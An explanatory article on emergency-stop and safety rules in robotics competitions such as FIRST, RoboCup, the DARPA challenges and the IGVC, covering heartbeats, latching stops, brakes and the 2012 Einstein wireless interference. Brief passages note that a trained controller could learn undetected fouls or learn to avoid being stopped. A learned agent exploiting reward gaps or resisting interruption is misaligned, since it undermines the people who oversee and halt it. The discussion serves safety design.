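# Safety rules in robotics competitions and what they show about constraining learned agents

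## The competitions and the risks their rules address

In a robotics competition, teams enter robots in a task, a race or a game. Some teams build the whole machine and others only program it, and the machines range from small drones to full-size trucks. The organisers must control powerful machines entered by strangers who want to win, and they have not checked all of the code. Their main tool is a rulebook, backed by referees and inspectors and sometimes by parts that every robot must carry.

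People who work on AI safety face a similar problem when they try to limit what an autonomous agent can do. Competition rulebooks interest them because organisers have applied the rules to real machines, entered by teams looking for an advantage, and have revised them year after year. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what controls the robot, which varies widely between competitions.

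### The FIRST competitions

FIRST (For Inspiration and Recognition of Science and Technology) is an American non-profit that the inventor Dean Kamen founded to interest young people in engineering. Its FIRST Robotics Competition is for students aged roughly 14 to 18. For the 2026 season, FIRST (2026) projected about 90,000 students on more than 3,700 teams from over 30 countries. Each January FIRST publishes a new game and manual, and teams then have a short season to build and program a robot for the game.

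In the 2026 game, two alliances of three robots share a carpeted field of about 8 by 16.5 metres. They collect balls, shoot them into a raised hub and climb a tower. For the first 20 seconds of a match, called the autonomous period, the robots run on their own programs. Student drivers then take over for two minutes and 20 seconds from behind a wall at the end of the field. Without its battery, a robot may weigh up to 115 pounds (52 kg), or 135 pounds (61 kg) with its padded bumpers. It may be up to 30 inches (76 cm) tall. FIRST writes the rules, and volunteer referees and inspectors apply them.

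The FIRST Tech Challenge is a related competition for ages 12 to 18, with smaller teams and robots and a new game every September. According to FIRST (2025), these robots also perform some tasks autonomously and others under driver control.

### RoboCup

RoboCup is an international research project built around contests for autonomous robots, which no one steers during a match. According to Smith (2026) in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, its founders set the goal in 1997 of fielding a robot team that could beat the human World Cup champions by 2050.

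For 2026, RoboCup merged two older leagues into a single Humanoid Soccer League. The new league held its first competition in Cologne in March, according to *RoboCup German Open 2026* (2026), a photo gallery by the Bremen team B-Human, and played at the world championship in Incheon, South Korea, that summer. RoboCup's call for participation, *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), sorts the robots by size. The small ones are under 110 cm and 15 kg, while the large ones may approach 190 cm and 80 kg, the build of a grown man. Most matches have only a few robots on each side, but on 5 July B-Human beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0 in the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

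The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's technical and executive committees write its rules and send drafts to the teams for comment. One such draft, *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026), gives some idea of how little information the robots receive from outside. They are to listen for the referee's whistle at kick-off, because the computer that announces the state of the game sends its "playing" signal ten seconds late. They may also send one another short radio messages, up to 12,000 per team per game.

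RoboCup's home league, RoboCup@Home, puts service robots in a furnished apartment. The University of Bonn (2026) reported that its team won a German competition in March 2026 with robots that followed complex voice commands, delivered orders in a restaurant they had not seen before and took laundry out of a washing machine. A person may ask the robot for something as part of a test but may not steer it, by remote control or by voice. In *RoboCup@Home Rules & Regulations*, Hart, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) ask that a robot fit through an average door, about 200 by 70 cm, and set no weight limit beyond what local building regulations allow for the floor. The technical committee writes these rules, referees, and discusses changes with the teams in a public repository.

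### The DARPA challenges

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run a series of prize competitions and written the rules for each. The Grand Challenge of March 2004 sent driverless vehicles along a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, a converted military Humvee, went farthest, covering a little over seven miles before it got stuck on an embankment. In the second Grand Challenge, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in six hours and 54 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour.

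The 2007 Urban Challenge moved the driverless cars to the streets of a closed air force base in California, where they had to deal with one another and with human-driven cars. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, with trials in 2013 and finals in 2015, was for emergency-response robots that could do tasks such as opening doors and turning valves in places too dangerous for people. Human operators did take part in this contest, from out of sight and over a deliberately poor communications link. In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams of robots mapped and searched tunnels and caves, mostly by themselves, because radio does not carry far underground.

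### Drone racing

In piloted drone racing, each pilot flies a drone by radio through a course of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world governing body for air sports, publishes international rules for the sport.

In autonomous racing, software replaces the pilot. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its second drone championship in January 2026, and every drone carried the same sensors: one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The league barred satellite positioning and laser scanners so that the teams would differ only in their software. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds. In some races, several drones flew at once and had to avoid each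 other. The American defence company Anduril has since set up its own autonomous drone contest, the AI Grand Prix.

### Remote control, programmed autonomy and learned control

Under remote control, a driver watches the robot and moves a stick, a radio carries the command, and the motors respond. Software on the robot still translates the stick movement into motor currents, but a person sees what is happening and can decide to stop.

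Pre-programmed autonomy replaces the driver with instructions that engineers wrote beforehand. The program uses sensor readings to identify which situation in its code applies, then carries out the matching action. It typically fails in situations the programmers did not anticipate. At the 2026 humanoid soccer tournament, for example, the UT Austin team's code for indirect free kicks repeatedly called for a pass to a teammate when no teammate was on the field (UT Austin, 2026). An engineer can find such a fault by reading the code, at least in principle, and correct the line responsible.

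A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers write the program's structure, which contains many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure. In reinforcement learning, a common method in robotics, the program acts repeatedly, usually in a simulator at first. A formula gives what happens a score, called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the numbers so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. The resulting controller may work very well, but no line in it corresponds to "pass to a teammate", so the engineers learn what it does mostly by running it.

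Real robots mix these methods. The UT Austin team coded its players' roles in advance (one goalkeeper and two strikers) and used reinforcement learning for finding the ball, moving about the field and adapting to opponents. A FIRST robot switches from programmed autonomy to remote control within a single match. So calling a competition "autonomous" means only that nobody is steering the robots. A person may have written their behaviour or a training procedure may have produced it, and the difference matters to anyone writing rules.

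### The team and the training procedure as optimisers

An optimiser is anything that searches for the options that score best on some measure. Every competition has at least one optimiser, the team. Engineers and drivers read the rules closely, look for the design and tactics that will earn the most points, and treat a penalty as one more deduction from their score. Even honest teams can therefore arrive at designs or tactics that the rule-writers did not want.

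FIRST expects some teams to look for ways around its rules. Its 2026 manual limits how far a robot may extend beyond its frame and excuses some violations caused by visible damage, but not when a team has designed a part to "break" so that it can claim the exception. Another rule bars teams from building major mechanisms before the season starts. FIRST also describes how a team might try to evade this rule by removing one small component from an old mechanism, so that it no longer counts as major, and putting it back later.

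When a team trains its controller, one optimization runs inside another. The team chooses a design *d* to maximize the expected value of *points(d) − penalties(d)*, and within that design, the training procedure adjusts the controller's parameters, *θ*, to maximize the expected value of *reward(θ)*. The team takes the rules into account because its members have read them and will suffer the penalties. The rules affect training only if someone arranges it, for instance by subtracting reward for a foul or by building the robot so that the foul is physically impossible.

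In robot soccer, a robot that takes a free kick may not touch the ball again until another player has. B-Human's software estimates which robot should go to the ball next, and after a free kick it adds a handwritten penalty of a few seconds to the kicker's estimate, which is large enough that a teammate gets the job. An engineer read the rule, understood its purpose and wrote it into the software. Training would teach a robot the same restraint only if double touches reduced its reward. If the simulator failed to detect some double touches, training could produce a robot that commits exactly those, even though no one on the team intended it.

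Teams and learned controllers also respond differently to enforcement. A team that receives a warning can change its robot or tactics before the next match, and it has reason to, because its members can be embarrassed and want to compete again next year. A learned controller usually enters a match with its parameters fixed, so a foul doesn't change it until the team retrains or overrides it. Rules that rely on reputation or fair play therefore affect a learned controller only through the people who trained it. A height limit checked with a measuring stick, or a switch that cuts the power, works the same way whatever controls the motors.

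### What can go wrong

Most of the hazards are mechanical. FIRST describes its competition as potentially full-contact. Six robots, each about as heavy as an adult, drive around a small field at once. Referees and field staff are close by, and the guardrail along the sides is only 20 inches (51 cm) tall. FIRST will shut off a robot for hazards such as parts flailing outside the field or a battery dragging on the floor. Other rules address stored energy. Teams may use compressed air, but not flammable gas or hydraulic fluid, and no circuit may create more than 24 volts.

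A home robot is slower and gentler, but people are within reach of its arm. Hart and colleagues forbid sharp edges and protruding parts that could hurt someone, require covers over the electronics and make obstacle avoidance mandatory. They also allow teams to run part of the robot's software on outside computers, over a network that the organisers do not guarantee, so the robot has to remain safe when the connection fails. The obvious risk with a large humanoid is a fall, since 80 kg of metal and batteries may land on someone nearby. A drone has spinning propellers and may crash if a fault occurs in flight.

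A prohibition is weaker evidence of danger than an accident report. FIRST bans switches containing liquid mercury, but it may have done so because one leaked or only because someone imagined that one could. Other competitions have had recorded accidents. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, the driverless cars of MIT and Cornell University collided at low speed. At the 2026 A2RL championship, an autonomous drone racing the human world champion, Minchan Kim, hit a gate and could not recover in the deciding heat of a best-of-nine contest. Both accidents involved only machines, on courses the organisers had laid out for them.

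FIRST begins its examples of dangerous operation with another hazard, uncontrolled motion that the drivers cannot stop. This makes all the other hazards worse, since a flailing arm or a wrong turn is a small matter if someone can halt the robot in time. Teams also worry about it themselves. For development and practice matches, B-Human uses a wireless emergency switch, built into its router, that can halt its robots at any moment.

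## How a stop command reaches the robot

A stop command may pass through a laptop, a radio link and two or three computers before it reaches the robot's motors, and any of them can fail. The designer therefore has to choose what the robot does when it receives nothing. A robot that uses a run signal, also known as a heartbeat, may move only while a message keeps arriving, so a failure stops it even if it was doing nothing wrong. The alternative is a stop signal, which lets the robot keep moving until a particular message arrives. If that message can't get through, a dangerous robot keeps moving.

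The designer must also choose how a stop ends. A latching stop stays in effect after the signal ends, until someone deliberately resets the system. Without latching, a robot may start again as soon as an official releases the button or the radio link comes back, perhaps while someone is bending over it.

### FIRST: permission renewed many times a second

Four controls can halt a robot during a FIRST Robotics Competition match. Each team works at a driver station, a shelf behind the wall at the end of the field, and FIRST puts an emergency stop (E-stop) on its left side and an autonomous stop (A-stop) on its right. The E-stop halts the robot at once, whatever its program is doing. The A-stop disables the robot (commands it to switch off all its outputs), but only for the rest of the autonomous period. The field has its own E-stop, and the scorekeeper can disable a robot from the match computer.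 An amber light above the driver station blinks after an A-stop and stays lit after any of the others.

All these controls belong to the Field Management System, the network of computers, sensors and lights that runs the match. According to the *FMS Whitepaper*, the system's server communicates with the robots only through the teams' laptops. It sends each robot's permitted state to the driver station program on the team's laptop, and the program passes it on by radio. *FMS to Driver Station*, an unofficial description of the protocol, gives the interval between the server's packets as 500 milliseconds. Unless the server sends an extra packet when someone presses a button, a stop command could take up to half a second just to reach the laptop.

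On the robot, the main controller (currently a computer called the roboRIO) relays the permission to the motor controllers, which feed current to the motors, over a CAN bus, a wired network also common in cars. WPILib, the project behind the standard software library for these robots, documents this step in its *FIRST CAN Device Specifications*. The roboRIO broadcasts a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, and one bit in it gives the motors permission to run. If a device receives no heartbeat for 100 milliseconds, it should behave as if the robot were disabled. The specification also includes a separate "Disable" message, on which every device should act immediately. This message is faster than waiting for the heartbeat to time out, but the timeout covers cases where the message never arrives.

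The earlier links have safeguards of the same kind, called watchdogs. A watchdog is a timer that shuts something down unless another part of the system keeps resetting it. When the laptop loses its connection to the field, a watchdog on the robot disables the robot. An older WPILib page, *Using the motor safety feature*, describes another watchdog that switches off every motor and actuator when the controller has received no valid data packet for 125 milliseconds. The same page describes a timer for each motor, which guards against a frozen program. A motor continues with its last command, so if a team's code locks up while the robot is driving forward, the robot keeps driving until something stops it.

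According to WPILib's *FRC Driver Station Powered by NI LabVIEW*, pressing Enter on the laptop disables the robot, and a combination of three other keys enables it again. Pressing the space bar triggers an emergency stop, which latches, so the robot cannot run again until someone reboots the roboRIO.

A run signal protects against lost contact, but not against a sender that keeps giving permission after it should have stopped. At the 2026 FIRST Championship, several matches on the Newton field ran too long. FIRST's *Newton Match Timing* (2026) describes how staff noticed the fault after match 35 and worked around it from match 64 onwards. The robots presumably stayed enabled during the extra time because the field kept sending them permission. A timeout on the robot would not have helped, since every message was arriving as it should.

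### The Grand Challenge: pause and disable

FIRST's drivers stand a few metres from their robots, but in DARPA's desert races the vehicles could be many miles from their teams. The organisers also might need to pause a vehicle without ending its race. DARPA at first expected each team to develop its own E-stop, but dropped that requirement after hearing from prospective entrants. Under DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2004 race, the agency lent every team the same radio receiver and operated all the stops itself.

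The receiver had two on/off outputs. The first commanded what DARPA called a normal stop, in which the vehicle's own computer promptly brought it to a halt with all systems still powered. The vehicle could drive on when the stop signal ended. The second output had to shut down the engine and any other systems necessary, such as the fuel pump. It was for a vehicle that had failed to respond to the first output or that the judges had disqualified. Engineers usually call the three states run, pause and disable.

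Only the disable command latched. DARPA preferred a pause that officials could switch on and off repeatedly and a disable that nobody could reverse by radio. A team could fit a switch on the vehicle to undo the latch, but someone had to walk up to the vehicle to use it. Each vehicle also needed manual E-stop buttons that triggered the disable mode. At least one button had to be within reach of a person standing anywhere around the vehicle, and people had to be able to press the buttons safely while it was moving at walking pace.

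A paused vehicle could start moving again on a radio command, so DARPA required a siren of at least 119 decibels (measured ten feet away) and flashing lights to run for five seconds before any movement. They also had to stay on when a vehicle had stopped by itself to work out a path, and turn off after an E-stop. Anyone approaching a stationary truck could therefore tell whether it might suddenly drive away.

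It is less clear whether the radio link carried a run signal or a stop signal. DARPA planned to start the race by establishing the E-stop links to all the vehicles at once, which suggests that the link itself gave permission to move. But under the rules, a vehicle resumes driving when the stop signal "is removed", which suggests that the link carried a stop signal. When DARPA published this version of the rules, it had not yet released the receiver's specifications. A truck that lost its radio link behind a hill would stop if it needed a run signal to move, but would keep driving if it stopped only on receiving a stop signal.

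### The Subterranean Challenge: three tiers

In the Subterranean Challenge the robots worked out of sight in tunnels and caves, and after each run DARPA's staff had to go in and fetch them. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a three-tier emergency stop system. Tier 1 was a wireless E-stop that each team built for its own robots, and tier 3 was a set of buttons on the robots themselves. For tier 2, DARPA supplied a radio receiver that teams had to install on every mobile robot heavier than half a kilogram. It let staff halt a robot from a safe distance before they approached. The receiver weighed 9 grams, so even a small drone could carry one.

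The receiver signaled the robot through a single pin, on which a low voltage meant normal operation and a high voltage meant stop. The pin was low at power-on, and when a stop signal arrived it went high and latched. The robot's computer had to keep checking the pin and bring the machine safely to a complete halt within 30 seconds of the signal.

This design signals only a stop, so a low pin might mean that nobody had sent a stop, that a stop had failed to get through, or that the receiver had just restarted. The robot's computer could not distinguish these cases from the pin alone.

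The latch was also easy to undo. A person could press a reset button on the receiver's circuit board or interrupt its power. A team's own software could also cancel a stop by sending the receiver a short command from the robot's computer over a data cable. DARPA prohibited this during official runs unless its staff had given permission, since a robot that resumed normal operation without DARPA's knowledge might endanger people nearby. But nothing in the receiver kept the software from sending the command, and the receiver would also return to "normal" if the robot briefly lost power.

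DARPA's transmitters made up for some of this. Once an official switched one on, it repeated the stop signal 5 to 30 times a second at full power, so a receiver that had restarted within range would soon latch again. Receivers could also pass the signal to one another, and the gates that DARPA had placed along the course to track robots could broadcast it. DARPA gave each team's receivers their own encryption key so that a stray signal could not stop a robot during a scored run. A "normal" reading at tier 2 was never to prevent a stop from tier 1 or tier 3.

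### Hardware stops at the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition

The Subterranean receiver relied on the team's computer to notice the stop and act on it. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), a contest for student-built autonomous vehicles at Oakland University in Michigan, does not allow this. For the 2025 event, IGVC's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2024) required both a red push button on the vehicle and a wireless E-stop, and both had to be "hardware based and not controlled through software". If the navigation program has crashed, a circuit that cuts the drive power will still work, but the computer may fail to read a pin that signals a stop.

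The IGVC also has judges, rather than the team, hold the wireless stop button during the performance events. At qualification, judges check that the button works from at least 100 feet away while the vehicle is driving itself. They do not need a complicated radio network because the course fits within 120 by 100 feet and a hardware governor limits every vehicle to 5 miles an hour, so a judge can keep up on foot. The rules do not specify what should happen if the radio link fails, so a team could use either a signal that keeps the vehicle running or one that stops it.

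DARPA could not have used this arrangement underground, at least for a robot several bends away from the nearest official. It could have required a hardware cut-off behind the tier 2 receiver, though cutting power is a poor way to stop a drone in flight.

### What packet loss does to each kind of signal

This illustrative example applies the timing of FIRST's wired heartbeat, 50 messages a second and a stop after five misses, to an imaginary radio link. Suppose the link loses each packet with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the robot stops after *n* losses in a row. How long will it run, on average, before it stops unnecessarily?

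Let *E*ₙ be the expected number of packets until *n* consecutive losses. To get there, the link must first produce *n* − 1 losses in a row, which takes *E*ₙ₋₁ packets on average, and then one more packet goes out. With probability *q* it is lost too and the robot stops. Otherwise the count goes back to zero and the whole wait begins again. So

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*ₙ, which gives *E*ₙ = (*E*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/*q*.

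Starting from *E*₀ = 0 and applying this *n* times gives

*E*ₙ = (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (*q*ⁿ(1 − *q*)).

If each packet has an independent probability *q* = 0.1 of being lost and the robot stops after *n* = 5 losses in a row, a false stop happens on average after about 111,110 packets, or 37 minutes at 50 packets a second. FIRST matches last less than three minutes, so most robots on such a link would finish a match without a false stop. With *q* = 0.5, the average falls to 62 packets, and the robot would stop about every 1.2 seconds. A designer can reduce false stops by making the robot wait for more losses, but this also delays real stops.

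| Packets lost | Stop after 5 losses (0.1 s) | Stop after 10 losses (0.2 s) | Stop after 25 losses (0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 minutes | 7 years | practically never |
| 50% | 1.2 seconds | 41 seconds | 16 days |
| 90% | 0.14 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

The times in the table are average intervals between false stops. A half-second timeout almost eliminates false stops on a link that loses half its packets, but hardly reduces them on one that loses nine in ten. A robot that is out of radio range will stop however long the timeout is.

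A stop signal tolerates a bad link much better than a run signal does, though it still needs a link. If a transmitter repeats the stop message five times a second, the slowest rate DARPA used, and the link loses 90% of packets, the chance that none gets through in ten seconds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The robot can also keep working without a link until someone wants to stop it. This may be one reason DARPA chose a stop signal for use underground, although its guide does not say so. A robot exploring a cave could be out of contact for minutes at a time, and one that needed a run signal would have stopped while doing what DARPA wanted to test. The guide does say that the transmitters stayed silent until someone needed them so that they would not interfere with the teams' own radios on the same band. A run signal would have had to occupy that band all the time.

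Real radio losses tend to come in bursts rather than independently, for example when a robot drives behind a metal structure. Five losses in a row are then far more common than the formula predicts from the average loss rate, so the calculation overstates the reliability of the run signal. It also overstates the reliability of the stop signal, because repeating the message for ten seconds helps little if the robot is behind a rock the whole time.

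In *Driver station disconnect issue*, a discussion on the forum of National Instruments, which makes the roboRIO controller, a mentor of FIRST Team 100 wrote that the 2024 software had made the disable function more responsive but had also caused more false disconnections. A reply confirmed that the developers meant to adjust the code and its values during testing. The mentor later reported that a robot at an event kept switching between "enabled" and "no robot communication" in a cycle of about half a second. This is one team's account, with no measurements of how often the problem occurred elsewhere, but a timeout too short for the link would be expected to cause this behavior.

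### Interference at the 2012 FIRST Championship

Because a robot stops when its run signal is interrupted, outsiders can also stop it by interfering with the signal. In the final rounds of the 2012 FIRST Championship in St. Louis, twelve teams played eight matches on a field called Einstein, and eight of their robots stopped responding to their drivers at some point. Some outages lasted a second or two and others almost a whole match. Staff suspected the field's wireless access point, replaced it and had two semi-finals replayed, but the failures continued.

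FIRST's *Einstein Investigation Report* (2012) describes how all twelve teams then sent their robots to New Hampshire, where FIRST staff and 18 outside experts and volunteers replayed the matches and tried to reproduce each failure. By then they knew of one deliberate cause, a person near the field using a phone to try to join a team's wireless network.

This person did not need the password. The robots used two versions of the same radio, and on the older one a failed login could cut the connection between a robot and its drivers if the access point was running a particular version of its firmware (its built-in software). FIRST had installed that version partway through the season because the previous one made access points reboot while staff were setting up matches. It had tested the new firmware for that fault and with working robots, but had not tried logging in with a wrong password.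 The wireless experts were not surprised that FIRST had missed this test, since a normal wireless network should have ignored the failed login.

The person later came forward and admitted to one attempt, against Team 2056 in a semi-final. Witnesses had seen someone repeatedly pick teams from a list on a phone and type rapidly during that match and two later ones.

FIRST examined 15 failures, counting each robot in each match separately, and listed the interference as a possible cause of nine. It considered only one of the nine confirmed, the one the person had admitted. It rated three as likely and five as plausible, though a wiring fault was an equally plausible explanation for one of those five. Two of the other plausible cases occurred in the last two matches, after staff had sent the person away from the field. FIRST attributed those two to interference because the outages were too short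 for a reboot and it had found no better explanation, which is fairly weak evidence. The usual short account, that a man with a phone ruined the championship, overstates the phone's role.

The other six failures had ordinary causes, such as a bad network cable and a radio that a team had connected to the wrong power outlet. Team 118's failure was the most instructive. Its program waited in a loop for a rotation sensor to read nearly zero, and a loose connection probably kept the reading too high. While the program was stuck, a second computer on the robot kept sending it camera data. The controller stored all incoming network messages in one buffer, which filled up in about four seconds. After that, the controller rejected every message from the drivers, including the command to reboot.

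If FIRST had relied on a stop signal sent over the network, Team 118's robot would have rejected that as well. With a run signal, the robot stops when the signal no longer arrives, so stopping it requires no room in the buffer. The controllers of that period used watchdogs, which, as National Instruments' *An Overview of FRC Watchdogs* explains, put a system into a fail-safe state when nothing resets them in time. An unresponsive robot on the Einstein field meant a lost chance at the title for the teams, but it was a much smaller safety problem than one that was still driving.

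The investigators also tried a more conventional attack, flooding a radio with disconnect messages, and could keep a robot out of action for an entire match. The field's detection system raised an alarm only after 90 seconds of sustained flooding, and it missed a slower attack. FIRST found no evidence that anyone had done this in St. Louis but could not rule it out. It returned to the older firmware for the following events and added failed logins to its tests. For later seasons, it planned to limit each team's data traffic and give control messages priority over video.

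Encryption of the kind DARPA used underground would not have prevented the interference in St. Louis. A secret key keeps an outsider from forging messages, but the outsider there only had to block them. If a robot stopped only when it received a stop signal, the same interference could keep it running after an official pressed the button. A competition with people close to the robots therefore has good reason to prefer robots that stop when they lose contact, even if that sometimes loses a team the match.

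### What a stop costs the competitor

The person with the best view of a malfunction is often a team member, who also has the most to lose from stopping the robot. In FIRST, an E-stop ends the robot's match. Suppose a robot turns the wrong way five seconds into the autonomous period and starts pushing against a wall. If the students use the E-stop, they lose the remaining two minutes and 35 seconds of play, even though only 15 seconds of that are autonomous and the drivers could probably take over without trouble. They might well wait instead. An A-stop disables the robot only for those 15 seconds, so they have much less reason to hesitate. For a fault that will persist under driver control, such as a jammed motor that has begun to smoke, they still have to use the E-stop and give up the match.

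Once a vehicle had left the starting line in the Grand Challenge, only DARPA could command a wireless stop; the teams could not. In the 2005 race, DARPA also subtracted the time a vehicle spent paused from its official time, so officials could hold it back to keep it clear of another vehicle without the delay affecting the result. A pause still carried some risk for the team. Under the 2004 rules, a vehicle that failed to move within ten minutes after DARPA restored the link counted as broken down, and if staff then had to push it out of the way, it was out of the race. In the Subterranean Challenge, staff used the tier 2 transmitters after the scored run was over, so a stop at that tier was unlikely to affect the result.

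The IGVC penalises a team for stopping its own vehicle. When a judge stops a vehicle, the run ends and the team keeps the distance it has covered, with no deduction for the stop. When the students stop it, the run also ends and they lose ten feet, or ten seconds if the judges are scoring the run by time. A team whose vehicle hits a barrel also loses ten feet and its run ends, while one whose vehicle brushes against a barrel loses five feet and can continue. A team that sees its vehicle heading for a barrel therefore can't improve its score by stopping it. If the students wait, the vehicle may still steer clear, and if it does not, they lose no more than they would have lost by pressing the button. They may still press it to save their vehicle from damage, which is one of the uses the organisers intended.

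The deduction presumably exists to discourage teams from ending a run just before a mistake that would lose them many points. A learned controller could be trained into the same behavior if its reward depended on such a score, and the theory of interruptible agents addresses how to keep a controller from learning to seek or avoid being stopped. The IGVC has a simpler remedy for human teams. It gives the wireless stop button to a judge, who loses nothing by pressing it.

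## What a robot must do when stopped

The same response to a stop command may be harmless in one robot and dangerous in another. A small wheeled robot on a flat floor rolls to a halt when its motors lose power, but a truck on a hill may roll backwards, a walking robot will probably collapse, and a drone will drop out of the air. Rule-writers therefore have to decide what condition the robot should end up in, which engineers call its safe state, and how it should get there.

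### Three categories of stop

Factory engineers have a standard vocabulary for this. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power of the actuators, the motors and other parts that make a machine move. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, gives the definitions:

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power immediately.
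- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power.

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an "uncontrolled stop" because nothing controls the machine's motion as it slows down. The choice of category depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, probably because a machine whose motors still have power can start again if its controller has a fault.

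A category 0 stop, like the IGVC's hardware stops, does not need a working computer. Category 1 and 2 stops need some part of the control system to work well enough to brake. They can leave the robot in a better position, but the fault that made someone press the button is more likely to make them fail.

Competition organisers seldom use these terms, and their rules do not always fit one category. In DARPA's Triage Challenge, robots look for casualties and assess their injuries. The June 2026 rules added guidance that the wireless E-stop should stop a ground robot's movement without powering down the robot (DARPA, 2026). A team could comply with a category 2 stop. It could also cut power to the wheels and leave the computers running, which would be category 0 because the categories concern only the actuators.

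The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB), which sends unmanned vehicles over courses of up to several kilometres, is just as hard to classify, because a team can meet its E-stop requirements with the drive power on or off. ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025), a draft for the 2026 event, requires an E-stop to stop the vehicle immediately and the brakes to hold it, even on a slope. The stop should latch, but the vehicle should be ready to drive on promptly once the stop ends.

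| Rule | What the robot does | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, disabled | Switches off all its outputs | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, disable | Shuts down the engine | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, pause | Halts under computer control, all systems powered | 2 |
| Subterranean Challenge, tier 2 | Comes safely to a complete halt within 30 seconds | 1 or 2 |
| Triage Challenge, ground robots | Stops moving but does not power down | Any, if the computers stay on |
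| ELROB | Halts at once and holds on a slope | Any, if the brakes hold |

### Brakes that work without power

A truck keeps moving after its engine shuts down. If it is travelling at 55 miles an hour (24.6 metres a second) and its brakes slow it at half the acceleration of gravity, it stops in *v*²/2*a*, or about 62 metres. If it only coasts, and rolling resistance slows it a tenth as hard, it needs about 620 metres, and on a downhill slope it may not stop at all. A vehicle therefore needs a way to apply its brakes after it loses power.

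Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes a stopping system that students at the California Institute of Technology designed for the first Grand Challenge. Their vehicle, a 1996 Chevrolet Tahoe, weighed about 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) and had a top speed of 55 miles an hour. On DARPA's pause command, the computer would release the throttle, press the brake fully and wait for permission to drive on. The disable command would bypass the computer. A separate circuit would cut power to the throttle and brake actuators, and the throttle would return to idle by itself. The brake actuator would stay where it was, so a solenoid (an electromagnetic catch) would release a gas spring, a cylinder of compressed gas that pushes out a rod, to force the brake pedal to the floor and hold it there. The same circuit served as a watchdog and would also stop the vehicle this way if the computers stopped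 responding.

The students left the steering powered because an unpowered steering actuator moves freely, and the truck might flip if the front wheels were turned when the brakes came on at high speed. The paper does not explain who or what would steer after a computer failure. The motor might hold the wheels at their last angle, which would prevent a sudden swerve but could not steer the truck around a rock. The team planned to test for such problems by cutting power to one component at a time.

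Overbot, another vehicle built for the Grand Challenge, also braked when its stop circuit lost power, but it used electricity to apply the brake. Nagle (2003), in *Emergency stop system*, explains that a relay (an electrically operated switch) had to stay energised for the computer to control the brake. The relay lost power if someone pressed a red button, or if the radio stop or the computer triggered the system. It then cut the ignition and connected the battery directly to the brake actuator, which pressed the brake until a sensor in the brake line detected enough pressure. A separate electromagnet released the throttle.

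A broken wire in the relay's circuit would therefore stop Overbot, just as a button would. A dead battery would leave the actuator with no power to apply the brake, whereas Team Caltech's spring would still work. Nagle's failure analysis lists four parts that the brake depended on (actuator, relay, pressure switch and circuit breaker), none of which had a backup, but it omits the battery. Nagle worried most about the pressure switch and considered leaving it out. Without it, the actuator would push until it stalled, and the circuit breaker would switch on and off to limit the current. This would eventually drain the battery but should keep the brakes on.

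A brake that holds without power makes a vehicle harder to remove. ELROB requires wheeled or tracked vehicles over 75 kg to have a mechanism that lets the wheels or tracks turn freely for towing. DARPA required instructions for releasing the brakes, and Team Caltech fitted a second gas spring that put the gearbox in neutral when its actuator lost power. If a vehicle does not respond to the E-stop, ELROB's organisers may stop it by other means, even if this damages it.

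### Robots that fall when the power goes

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, mostly with its leg motors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, which may keep such a robot's arm from hitting someone but then make the whole robot fall on them.

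At the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials in December 2013, tethers caught robots that fell, according to Robohub. DARPA removed the safety tethers, power cords and network cables for the finals in June 2015, a change it had announced in 2014 (Robohub, 2014). Gill Pratt, DARPA's programme manager, said teams could decide how much risk to take in training, "but come the DRC Finals, the cords are cut" (Defense Update).

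DARPA also required all 25 finalists to fit a wireless emergency stop, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Humanistic Robotics Teams up with DARPA to Elevate Safety* (2015), a press release from the device's supplier. If officials cut the power to a standing biped, it would fall unless an overhead rope held it up.

Many of the robots fell without anyone stopping them. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and other members of team WPI-CMU, examines the failures using videos and other teams' accounts. Most of the humanoids fell, and no biped that fell got up again. The usual cause was an error by the robot or its operators, such as pushing too hard on something and tipping over. The top six teams all had major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too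 fast, although hurrying caused operators to make mistakes.

WPI-CMU's own robot, an Atlas built by Boston Dynamics, did not fall in either of its two runs. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, attribute this partly to software that stopped the robot when it was about to lose its balance. The software tracked a quantity called the corrected capture point, which predicts where the robot's weight is heading. In one horizontal direction it is

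*ξ* = *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + *Δ*,

where *c* is the position of the centre of mass, *v* its velocity, *z* its height and *g* the acceleration of gravity. *Δ* is a correction for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back on the robot's hand, and for errors in the model of the robot's weight.

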